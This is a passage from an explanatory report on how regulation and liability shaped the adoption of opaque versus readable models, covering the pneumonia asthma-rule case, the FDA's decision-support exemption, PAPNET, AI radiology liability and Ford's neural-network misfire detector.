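| Neural networks, new training methods | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Neural networks, standard training | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| If-then rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

With all the data, the best network led logistic regression by 0.09. Much of that lead came from the regression getting worse when trained on more cases, which the team tentatively blamed on its own method of choosing inputs. The 35 rules, which a doctor could read, trailed the best network by only 0.012, too little to be statistically reliable on 686 patients. So a hospital that insisted on a readable model need not have given up much accuracy.

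The 2005 paper nevertheless argued for using the most accurate model available. Doctors had admitted 59 per cent of the test patients, and the network would have admitted 43 per cent. Five of the 394 patients the network would have sent home had a dire outcome, as did five of the 280 whom doctors had treated at home. Following the network's advice in every American emergency department would have saved about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

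Of the 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital, and the estimate depends on the team's assumption that they would have done just as well at home.

### The asthma rule

The neural networks were strong candidates for the clinical trial the researchers planned, but they never reached it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The rule-writing program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true of the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

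Suppose that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, only 5 in 100 die because they get intensive care, but 20 in 100 would die at home. The records include only the death rate with intensive care, so a model trained on them ranks asthmatics among the safest patients. If a hospital follows the model's advice and sends them home, 15 more in every 100 die.

Testing on held-back patients cannot reveal this fault, because those patients received the same care. Asthmatics in the test set also survived more often, so a model that had learned the rule would score better for it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that they had to assume anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Checking this properly would have meant sending patients home at random, which they considered unethical.

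The networks had surely learned the pattern too, since the rule-writing program had found it. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthmatics or removing asthma from its inputs. The team rejected the networks because it could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy is protective. The logistic regression had the asthma fault as well, but the researchers could find the weight and change it, so they went ahead only with models they could read.

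Caruana and colleagues attribute the rejection to patient safety, summed up in the phrase "do no harm". Neither they nor the 1997 paper mentions liability. A hospital's lawyers might well have objected too, but there is no sign that anyone asked them. Caruana gave this explanation about two decades later, in a paper promoting a readable method, which is a reason for caution. But he had helped build the networks, so he was describing the rejection of his own work.

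The episode is good evidence that people will reject an opaque model they already have and explain why. It provides little evidence about the effect of law, and those who rejected the model were researchers preparing a trial, with no product to sell.

### One curve for each fact

By 2015 Caruana's team had a method that might have avoided the choice. A generalised additive model replaces a scorecard's single coefficient for each input with a curve, which can be flat up to age 50 and then climb. The version used by Caruana and colleagues also has terms for pairs of inputs:

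ln(odds of death) = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two facts together, which the team draws as a heat map. Training fits the single curves first, then searches the remaining errors for pairs that matter. For the 14,199 pneumonia patients, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, whereas among those without cancer, risk rose with age.

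A prediction is a sum that a doctor can follow. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If asthma subtracts 0.3 and nothing else about the patient matters, the total is −1.15, or a 24 per cent chance of death. An expert who sees the asthma term can change it without altering the rest of the model. Setting it to zero raises the estimate to 30 per cent, and redrawing it as +0.3 raises it to 37 per cent.

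The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may seek care earlier and receive more of it. The heart rate curve also revealed that staff had entered 0 for 91 per cent of patients, either because nobody had measured their heart rate or because it was normal.

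The model with pairs scored an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same patients, so the readable model roughly matched them. Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), a conference abstract, also reports that it was as accurate as the best of those networks.

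Reading the curves still takes judgement. They show correlations in the records, and a curve can change shape when someone adds or removes a related input and retrains the model. A doctor would question a protective effect of asthma, but would find it much harder to decide what to do about the age curve's jumps in risk at 67 and 86. The team wondered whether retirement explained the first jump and whether doctors treat people over 85 differently, but could not tell.

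The team trained a second model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. It matched the best tree-based method, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had more than 4,000 terms, far too many for an expert to check one by one. The team therefore sorted the terms for each patient and showed those that raised the risk most, producing something similar to a list of reason codes.

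### The exemption in the Cures Act

American law treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which can mean review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, took some of this software out of the definition. A program for health professionals falls outside it if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or measuring system.
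2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

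The last condition is unusual because it rewards reviewable reasoning. A software maker that lets doctors check its advice may avoid a whole regulatory process, whereas a lender that sends accurate reason codes is only obeying the law. The value of the exemption depends on what the FDA accepts as a basis for review.

The FDA issued its guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. At a public meeting recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), its staff said the advice on independent review had not fundamentally changed. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the maker should state who the software is for, which inputs it needs and why they matter. It should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it learned from and how it performed in clinical studies. With each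 recommendation, the software should show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. The 2026 text adds that the maker should put the most useful information first, to avoid overloading the doctor.

None of this requires a readable model. The FDA applies the same advice however complex the software is, and lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches. Large language models are opaque and far bigger than any network in the pneumonia study, but an FDA official said at the public meeting that software built on one may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the statute another way.

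The condition still excludes some software from the exemption. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. The maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and publishes summary results. The program is still a device, because the doctor cannot tell which facts it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the advice. A maker could supply the information about variables with an after-the-fact explanation, or by using an additive model, whose terms can be read directly.

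The FDA also considers urgency because it expects automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestions, to get worse when they have no time to think. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, however well its output is explained. The 2022 guidance also counted urgency against a program under the exemption's condition on recommendations, but since 2026 urgency has counted only under the condition on independent review.

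The pneumonia models are a useful test case for the exemption. Their inputs are mostly ordinary medical information, including X-ray findings already read by a person. A single risk score is no longer an obstacle, since in 2026 the FDA decided not to enforce the device rules against software that gives one answer where only one is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency left "clinically appropriate" undefined. It is harder to judge whether the models' predictions are too urgent. The FDA accepts forecasts of complications 90 days after a lung transplant but rejects forecasts of heart trouble within the next 24 hours, and admission from an emergency department lies somewhere between them.

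Even if a pneumonia network qualified for the exemption, the doctor might not catch the asthma fault. If the screen named asthma as a key variable without showing that it had lowered the predicted risk, most doctors would assume it had raised it. The researchers of the 1990s wanted an expert to inspect and correct the whole model before anyone used it, whereas the exemption relies on each doctor to notice bad recommendations one patient at a time.

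### Whether makers changed their designs

The clearest account of the law affecting design concerns the number of options a program shows. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a program had to offer several options to qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics often complained that this forced developers to build "artificial choice" into tools when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. Any developers who did this could meet the requirement by adding options to the output, without changing the underlying model. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute and was holding back new products.

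Lawyers now advise makers on how to stay within the exemption. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) tells investors and product leaders to use ordinary clinical information, offer options instead of commands, and make the reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. This advice is good evidence that the exemption matters commercially, but it doesn't show what makers built. A maker's design documents, or a comparison of its product labels before and after September 2022, would be better evidence. Such evidence is hard to collect, partly because the maker of a qualifying program doesn't have to describe its design in an FDA submission.

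The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so it gives the makers of that software no such encouragement. A program that takes a radiologist's written finding of low bone density and suggests follow-up tests can qualify. If the same program measured bone density from the scan itself, it would be a medical device, even if its model were a ten-line points table.

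## Medical imaging: opaque networks approved, then frozen

Makers of software that reads medical images need the FDA's permission to sell it, but this has not kept neural networks out. The FDA approved one for examining cervical smears in 1995, and about three-quarters of the AI devices it has since allowed onto the market are for radiology.

### PAPNET and the missed smear

A Pap smear is a sample of cervical cells spread on a glass slide. A technician searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells, which doctors can treat before they become cancer. A seriously abnormal smear may contain fewer than a dozen such cells among hundreds of thousands of normal ones, according to the annual report (*Form 10-K*, 1999) of NetMed, which marketed PAPNET in Ohio and several other states. Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* cites a National Institutes of Health estimate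 that even skilled technicians can report 20 per cent of abnormal smears as negative. About half of these errors come from poor samples, and the rest from technicians overlooking abnormal cells.

PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, let laboratories recheck smears that a technician had passed as negative. Its neural network picked out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on each slide and enlarged them for a reviewer to judge. Nobody could tell from the network's weights why it had chosen a cell, but the reviewer could judge the cell without knowing. She could dismiss a healthy cell that the network had picked, but she had no way to notice an abnormal one it had left out.

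Neuromedical sent the FDA results from 10 laboratories and 12,052 samples, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*. In one test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97 per cent, The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported. Koss, Sherman and colleagues, in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, examined 487 archived negative smears from 228 women with cervical disease, and PAPNET identified 72 women whose earlier smears laboratories had misread. This is good evidence that the network could find cells people had missed, but a poor guide to routine work, where very few women with negative smears are ill.

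In August 1995 the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended approving PAPNET, and the agency did so that November. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) limits it to rescreening smears already reported as negative, in addition to a laboratory's ordinary quality checks. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the agency later let Neuromedical Systems advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed smears as a person re-examining the same number of slides.

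NetMed's sales pitch for PAPNET included a lower chance of malpractice litigation for both the doctor and the laboratory. Relias Media reports that cervical smears made up a third of malpractice cases in this branch of pathology in 1994 but 77 per cent of the money paid out. Federal rules added to the legal risk by requiring a laboratory that finds a serious abnormality to re-examine the woman's smears from the previous five years and send her doctor a corrected report if it finds an error that affects her care. Neuromedical also advertised directly to doctors and women, hoping they would ask laboratories for the test.

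Few laboratories adopted PAPNET. Jack Bierig, general counsel of the College of American Pathologists, told Relias Media that PAPNET was definitely not the standard of care and that the mere existence of a new technology does not create a duty to use it. Because most careful laboratories did without PAPNET, the same law that made laboratories fear liability for missed smears also protected those that declined to buy it. A clinic in Pensacola, Florida, considered PAPNET in August 1997 partly to reduce its liability, but declined because its pathologists were unenthusiastic and each patient would have had to pay about $40.

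By a rough calculation, a laboratory that paid for PAPNET itself and cared only about lawsuits would probably have lost money on it. Suppose 5 in 100 smears are abnormal and the laboratory misses one of the five. It reports 96 smears as negative, and rescreening them all costs $3,840. Only half of missed smears contain abnormal cells for the network to find, so each one found costs $7,680. The average payout on a cervical smear claim against a pathologist was $116,560 in 1995, so the laboratory would gain only if more than one in 15 of the smears PAPNET caught would otherwise have led to a payout of that size. The true proportion was probably lower, because many abnormal smears show mild changes that never become cancer.

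Medicare and many private insurers paid little or nothing for the test. Neuromedical was worth $400 million at its peak, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*. In 1998 it announced that it would seek approval for PAPNET to screen smears first, which would have saved technicians' time, but it filed for bankruptcy in March 1999 before submitting the application. A competitor, AutoCyte, bid about $12 million for its intellectual property. NetMed and In Vivo blame cost, insurers and the market for the failure, not the opacity of the network. The FDA has since authorised a successor, Hologic's Genius system, which also uses AI on digital images of cervical smears.

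### Clearance by comparison and by results

Device makers can reach the American market by three main routes. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the share of AI devices that had taken each route by October 2023, when the FDA listed 691 such devices.

| Route | Devices it is meant for | What the maker must show | Share of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
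| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to one already on sale | Same intended use, and no technical difference that raises different questions of safety or effectiveness | 96.7% |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk | Usually, independent clinical evidence | 0.4% |

None of these routes requires the network to be interpretable. A maker typically tests its software on scans that experts have labeled, then counts the abnormalities it caught and the false alarms it raised. A De Novo device can serve as the comparison for later 510(k) applications, so the first maker of a new kind of network opens the 510(k) route to its competitors.

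This fits the performance hypothesis, since regulators approve devices on their results, but the evidence is often limited. IntuitionLabs cites a review of the 691 devices that found 1.6 per cent reported data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1 per cent reported what happened to patients. Makers had recalled 5.8 per cent of the devices, mostly because of software faults.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, only 42 of them from before 2016. The agency authorised 335 in 2025. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries. Radiology accounted for 76 per cent of the list at the end of 2025 and for 135 of the 181 devices added in the first half of 2026. Radiology suits neural networks for reasons unrelated to law, since hospitals already store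 scans as digital files and a radiologist has usually written down what each one shows.

### Why makers freeze their models, and how they can plan to change them

A maker that retrains a network must test it again because the old results no longer apply. The FDA also requires a new submission for changes that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness, and the median wait for an AI device in 2025 was 142 days. Makers therefore have good reason to leave a network frozen even when they have newer and better scans to train it on.

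A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree future updates with the FDA in its original application. In the plan, the maker lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their effect on patients. It can then release any update covered by the plan without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, and 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had one.

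Caption Guidance, an early example, uses a neural network to show a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe across a patient's chest to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it on 240 patients, and cardiologists judged 237 of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in February 2020, with a change control plan. The agency requires devices of this type to have a protocol for future changes that sets the measurements and pass marks in advance.

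An imaginary network that flags bleeding on brain scans shows how such a protocol works. The cleared version caught 360 of 400 bleeds and raised 32 false alarms on 400 healthy scans. Under its plan, the maker may retrain it on images from more brands of scanner, but may not use it for a new purpose. Each new version must do at least as well on the same 800 scans, which the maker keeps out of training, both overall and for each brand separately. After retraining, the network catches 372 bleeds and raises 30 false alarms. But it catches only 41 of the 50 bleeds recorded by one older brand, while the original caught 45. The maker cannot release this version under the plan, even though it is better overall.

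The 800 test scans also become less reliable as a check if the maker reuses them too often. If it tries 20 versions on the same scans, one may pass by luck, so a careful protocol limits the number of attempts or adds new scans.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

A patient harmed by a faulty device can usually sue its maker under state product liability law. But federal law forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. A jury's finding that a design is defective may count as such a requirement, in which case federal law blocks, or pre-empts, the claim.

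The Supreme Court has treated medical devices differently depending on their route to market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims over a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance, which is mainly about whether a device is equivalent to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims over a heart catheter with premarket approval, for which the FDA had examined safety and effectiveness directly. Duffourc and Gerke (2024) conclude in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* that pre-emption will probably protect AI makers with premarket approval but not the vast majority, who have 510(k) clearance.

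PAPNET had premarket approval, but its sellers could not count on a ruling that came 12 years later. Papnet of Ohio's *Form S-4* (1996), a document for investors from the company that became NetMed, warned that the company might be liable if the system proved inaccurate. The company had no product liability insurance of its own and relied on Neuromedical's policy.

The Court's distinction gives the strongest protection from lawsuits to makers who supply the most evidence. This may be a weak incentive, because a device's risk and novelty largely determine its regulatory route. For the same reason, the small number of AI devices with premarket approval does not show that makers prefer quick clearance to that protection.

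Makers of cleared devices can also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker who properly warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient. The doctrine fits software that marks a scan for a radiologist to interpret. The patient can still sue the radiologist, but must show that the radiologist's work fell below the standard of care. Duffourc and Gerke worry that some injured patients will have no one to hold responsible, particularly when an opaque model worked as designed and its maker followed the safety rules.

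The eye-screening system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, decides without a doctor whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist, using retinal photographs taken by clinic staff. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. Its maker accepted liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as directed, and took out malpractice insurance. A clinic would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as losing a referral letter. The maker had a commercial reason to accept liability, because a family doctor who cannot interpret retinal photographs cannot check the result, and might refuse to buy the system if she could be liable for its mistakes.

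IDx-DR is also easier to follow than many imaging networks because it has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and combines their results. The maker's acceptance of liability may have encouraged this design, but so may the training of its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff. One company's promise is weak evidence of how other companies would respond to the same liability.

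### The radiologist who overrules the software

If a radiologist dismisses an AI warning that proves correct, the patient's lawyer can show the warning to the jury. In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave 1,334 American adults an account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the team randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the account. One did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either caught or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

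AZmed, which sells AI radiology software, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9 per cent of participants judged against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had caught. About 56 per cent did so when the account did not mention AI, and about 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed. A correct AI warning counted heavily against the radiologist. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, since the six-point gap could easily be chance in groups of this size.

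AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less severe on radiologists who had disagreed with the AI when they were told its error rate. The imaginary bleed detector shows why the error rate matters. It catches 90 per cent of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 8 per cent of healthy scans. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have a bleed, it correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 78 others. A radiologist who dismissed every warning would be right in about four out of five cases, but jurors who hear only about the one correct warning cannot know that.

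Bernstein's team then tested with 282 participants whether the order of work matters. In one version of the case, AI flagged a brain scan and a radiologist then read it as normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan alone first and again with the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that the result may not predict real verdicts. Jurors in a real trial hear opposing experts and reach a decision together. A hospital could still adopt double reading without changing the network, but it would lose some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

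The experiments give hospitals reasons both to adopt AI and to avoid it. A hospital without AI has no dismissed warnings that a lawyer could use against it, but its radiologists will probably miss more. Suppose they miss 100 bleeds, every miss goes to trial, and the verdicts match the experiment's percentages. Without AI, the hospital loses 56 cases. With AI, it loses fewer than 56 if misses fall to 76 or fewer, even if every one involves a dismissed warning. A tool that prevents a quarter of misses would therefore reduce the hospital's liability, while one that prevents only a tenth might increase it.

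The balance would also change if most hospitals bought these tools. Courts consider medical advances when they set the standard of care, so a hospital might one day have to defend not using AI, whereas laboratories did not have to defend not using PAPNET. As their publicists describe them, neither experiment varied whether the AI could explain its warning, so they do not show whether a readable tool would protect radiologists better than an opaque one.

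FDA clearances show what manufacturers offer for sale, but purchases may depend more on reimbursement than on liability. According to a trade report quoted by IntuitionLabs, Medicare's administrators had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices by mid-2024.

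## Engine control: an emissions rule that brought a neural network into the car

A petrol engine misfires when the fuel in one of its cylinders fails to burn. The driver may not notice, but the unburned fuel can overheat and ruin the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust. American regulators therefore require cars to detect their own misfires. In 2004 Ford used a neural network to meet that requirement on a 12-cylinder sports car, because its conventional methods could not pass the legal test.

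### What the crankshaft shows

Production cars had no sensor that measured combustion directly, so engineers inferred misfires from the motion of the crankshaft, the shaft that the pistons turn. A sensor times each tooth of a wheel on the shaft as it passes. On a 36-tooth wheel at 3,000 revolutions a minute, a tooth passes every 0.56 milliseconds. Each normal firing gives the shaft a small push that makes the next few teeth arrive slightly early, and this push is missing after a misfire.

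In *Neural Networks in Automotive Applications* (2008), Danil Prokhorov explained why the signal is harder to read than this suggests. He worked at Toyota's technical centre in Michigan and had earlier written papers on misfires with Ford's researchers. The engine's speed varies whenever the driver moves the pedal or the road changes. The crankshaft is also slightly springy, and its twisting can make a normal firing look like a misfire or hide a real one. In Prokhorov's sample recording, misfires are easy to tell from normal firings at some moments and overlap with them at others.

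Misfires are harder to detect in engines with more cylinders. Each cylinder fires once every two revolutions and pushes for about half a revolution. In a four-cylinder engine the pushes come one after another, so a missing one leaves a clear gap. In a V-12, three cylinders push at any moment, so when one misfires the other two cover much of the gap. At 6,000 revolutions a minute a V-12 also fires 600 times a second, which gives its computer 1.7 milliseconds to check each firing.

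### The legal test

On-board diagnostics is the software that checks a car's emissions equipment and turns on the "check engine" light. The California Air Resources Board set two misfire tests for cars from the 2004 model year. Over every 200 revolutions, the system must detect the percentage of misfires that would damage the catalytic converter. Over every 1,000, it must detect the percentage that would raise emissions to more than 1.5 times the legal standard. If these percentages are very low, the maker may instead use 5 per cent for the first test and 1 per cent for the second. A V-12 fires 6,000 times in 1,000 revolutions, so 1 per cent is 60 misfires.

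The system must also identify the misfiring cylinder, so that a mechanic knows where to start. The hardest requirement is that monitoring must begin by the end of the second revolution after the engine starts and continue at nearly every speed and load at which the engine is driving the car. Like the proposed saw standard, the rule specifies results and lets the maker choose the method.

The rule also allows an exception for large engines. If an engine has more than eight cylinders and proven technology cannot cover the whole range, the maker can ask the state to accept partial coverage. The system must still detect misfires as fully as the technology allows, and under all the driving conditions of the standard emissions test. Aston Martin, which Ford then owned, could have applied for this waiver instead of using a neural network. But the rule counts a technology as proven if it achieves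 compliance on other engines, so one maker's success with a V-12 could make the waiver harder for other makers to get. Osorio alleged that the toolmakers feared a similar effect from SawStop.

### The sports car and the van

Ford had been working towards this for more than a decade. Around 1990, Marko explained in *Neural Network Application to Diagnostics and Control of Vehicle Control Systems* that new legislation had turned his team at Ford towards faults that a car must catch as they happen. The team trained a network on data from a car driven over potholes and through hard acceleration and braking. The network flagged 13 of 7,432 normal samples as misfires and missed 4 of 154 deliberate misfires. Marko suspected that some of the 13 were real, unintended misfires, but the team had no independent detector to check against. The network also needed far more computing power than an engine's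 microcontroller could supply.

*Misfire detection using a dynamic neural network with output feedback*, a patent by Wu and Lee assigned to Chrysler, described a similar network. In *Detection of Engine Misfire Events using an Artificial Neural Network*, Nareid and Lightowler (2004) proposed running one on dedicated hardware to reduce the load on the engine's main processor. They also started from the requirements of environmental law.

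The 2005 Aston Martin DB9 was the first car with a neural network in its engine control module, according to *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood* (Thomas, 2004), an article for Ford's own news service. Craig Stephens, who managed Ford's research on advanced engine controls, said that a V-12 fires too often for conventional computing to meet the legal requirements. Ford put the network on a separate chip that cost about $5.

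Stephens's team drove a car under as many conditions as they could and made it misfire in every way they could think of. They trained the network on about 70 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest, then ran a final test on new recordings from a different car. The second car was important because two engines of the same design differ slightly, for example in the spacing of the teeth on the crankshaft wheel, and a network might learn the quirks of the first. Thomas gives no error rates for either test.

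Ford's Econoline van is better evidence of the law's influence. In a technical description of its 2005 vehicles, Ford (2007) listed two conventional methods of detecting misfires and noted that they covered the full range required by law on every engine except the 6.8-litre V-10. For 2006, Ford gave the Econoline a neural network with 23 units and 469 coefficients to detect misfires (Ford, 2007, a later edition). It used the network only in vans for California and the "Green States", which follow California's emissions rules. Those vans differed from the ones it sold elsewhere only in their engine computer.

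This is close to the ideal comparison, in which the same lender must explain its loans but not its brochures. Ford sold the same van under two sets of rules and used the opaque model only where the stricter rule applied. The comparison is not perfect, because Ford called this a pilot and also fitted the network to vans with two smaller engines, which by its own account did not need it. Ford may have wanted a single computer for the whole range. Even so, the evidence that a legal demand brought an opaque model into a product is stronger here than in medical imaging, where the FDA allowed networks but did not create the need for them.

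Ford had dropped the network by the 2008 model year, when Ford (2008) listed only the two conventional methods and gave no reason. In its description of 2015 vehicles, Ford (2014) reported that an improved conventional method covered the full range on engines with eight and ten cylinders, mostly without a separate chip. The method works partly by comparing each cylinder with the one that fires a revolution later, which an engineer can follow. Ford may have preferred a method its staff could understand, or may just have wanted to save the cost of the chip, but in either case the network had an advantage only until a simpler method could pass the test.

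Skip-fire engines, a newer design, have revived the idea. They save fuel by deliberately leaving some cylinders unfired, so the normal pattern of pushes on the crankshaft keeps changing. *Machine Learning for Misfire Detection in a Dynamic Skip Fire Engine* (Chen, Mandal and colleagues, 2018) describes one network that predicts the crankshaft's acceleration, for comparison with the measured value, and another that flags misfires directly. Both detected more than 95 per cent of misfires in road tests. The legal pressure also continues, since the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, bases its exhaust thresholds for cars from the 2027 model year on the same Californian rule.

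### Why a false alarm was the worse error

Stephens called false alarms the most serious errors, because they turn on the "check engine" light and send customers to the garage with nothing to repair. The DB9's system shuts down a misfiring cylinder to protect the catalytic converter, so a false alarm could also reduce the engine's power.

As with the brain-bleed detector, real faults are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate is expensive. If 1 per cent of cars develop a misfire in a year, and the system catches them all but also turns on the warning light in 1 per cent of the others, about half of the resulting garage visits are wasted. The maker will probably pay for these while the guarantee lasts. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong cannot tell from the network why the light came on, and may replace a good part to satisfy the customer.

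Missing an individual misfire matters much less, because a faulty cylinder usually keeps misfiring. A dead cylinder in a V-12 misfires 500 times in 1,000 revolutions, so a detector that caught only one in five would still count 100, well above the threshold of 60. Intermittent faults are easier to miss.

The same threshold keeps scattered errors from turning on the warning light in a healthy car. Marko's early network wrongly flagged 0.17 per cent of normal samples. At that rate a healthy V-12 would produce about ten false detections in 1,000 revolutions, too few to reach the threshold. Errors that come in bunches, as they might on a cobbled street, could still turn on the light. The Californian rule therefore lets makers switch the monitor off on rough roads, during manual gear changes and in a few other conditions, but only for as long as they need to avoid false detections. The regulator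 accepted some missed misfires so that drivers could trust the warning light.

Neither error was likely to lead to an injury suit, since a missed misfire mainly pollutes the air and damages the owner's car. The pressure on Ford came from certification, which required the detector, and from maintenance, where false alarms were expensive.

### Frozen weights and a changing memory

A controller, which acts on the engine instead of just monitoring it, must handle conditions that change as the car ages, carries a load or climbs a hill. Prokhorov compared two ways to build one from a neural network. In the first, the network keeps learning, so its weights change as the car is driven. In the second, the maker freezes the weights before sale, but the network is recurrent, meaning that it reuses some of its own results as inputs at the next step, and these act as a memory.

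A toy controller for idling speed shows how a frozen controller can adapt. It aims for 700 revolutions a minute and holds one number in memory, s, which sets the throttle. At each step it computes

new s = s + 0.1 × (700 − engine speed)

Suppose the engine idles at 5 × s, so an s of 140 gives 700. The driver then turns on the air conditioning, which slows the engine by 100. The speed drops to 600 and s rises to 150. This brings the speed up to 650 and s to 155, then the speed to 675, and so on until s settles at 160 and the engine is back at 700. The controller has adapted to the air conditioning without any change to its formula, whereas a controller of the first kind would change the 0.1.

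A recurrent network has many such remembered numbers, and training determines how it updates them. Prokhorov trained one with ten recurrent units to tell a sine wave from a sawtooth wave. After 100 steps both signals dropped to zero, so the network could label them only from what it had stored earlier. It still gave the right labels when he kept the signals at zero for 200 steps longer than in training.

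Prokhorov favoured frozen recurrent networks mostly for practical reasons. A network that does not learn on the road needs less computing in the car. Its makers can train it in a simulator, expose it there to faults and disturbances, and test the version they will sell. Controllers that learn on the road need a detailed mathematical analysis with many assumptions, and they usually forget what they learned earlier. He still preferred learning in use where a fault changes a machine permanently. If a garage will repair the fault, he thought frozen weights more suitable, presumably because a controller that had adapted to the broken part would have to adapt again after the repair.

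Ford's misfire monitors show a drawback of learning on the road. The misfire network's weights never changed there, but the monitors learn a few dozen corrections for uneven teeth on the crankshaft wheel, and they accept a correction only if repeated measurements agree to within about 1 per cent. In the 2006 vans, disconnecting the battery erased these corrections, and the monitor stayed off until the van had slowed from 60 to 40 miles an hour without braking, up to three times. By 2015 Ford was measuring the corrections at the factory on most petrol vehicles and storing them permanently.

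American makers of medical imaging software freeze their networks largely because changes can require a new FDA submission. Prokhorov chose the same design because of computing demands and the need for testing. A frozen model in a product is therefore weak evidence that a regulator required it.

Prokhorov thought the "black-box" nature of neural networks was one reason carmakers used so few of any kind, but he found business conservatism and existing systems "perhaps more compelling", since trying something new costs money and may fail. Engine makers already had lookup tables, which store the best settings for each combination of conditions. Building one means measuring an engine on a test stand, and the work multiplies with every input. If each input is measured at ten levels, four inputs need 10,000 measurements and six need a million. Prokhorov expected networks to spread where the alternatives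 were much worse or didn't exist. The DB9 fits that expectation, and so does the network's later disappearance from Ford's vans.

### How many clean trials are enough

Since nobody can read a network's weights to see whether it will fail, Prokhorov proposed counting. Suppose that each trial has an unknown probability p of failure. The chance of N trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. A maker wants to rule out a failure rate of ε or worse. If p is at least ε, the chance of a clean run is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the maker wants this to be no more than a small number κ:

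(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ κ

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln κ. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − ε) reverses the inequality:

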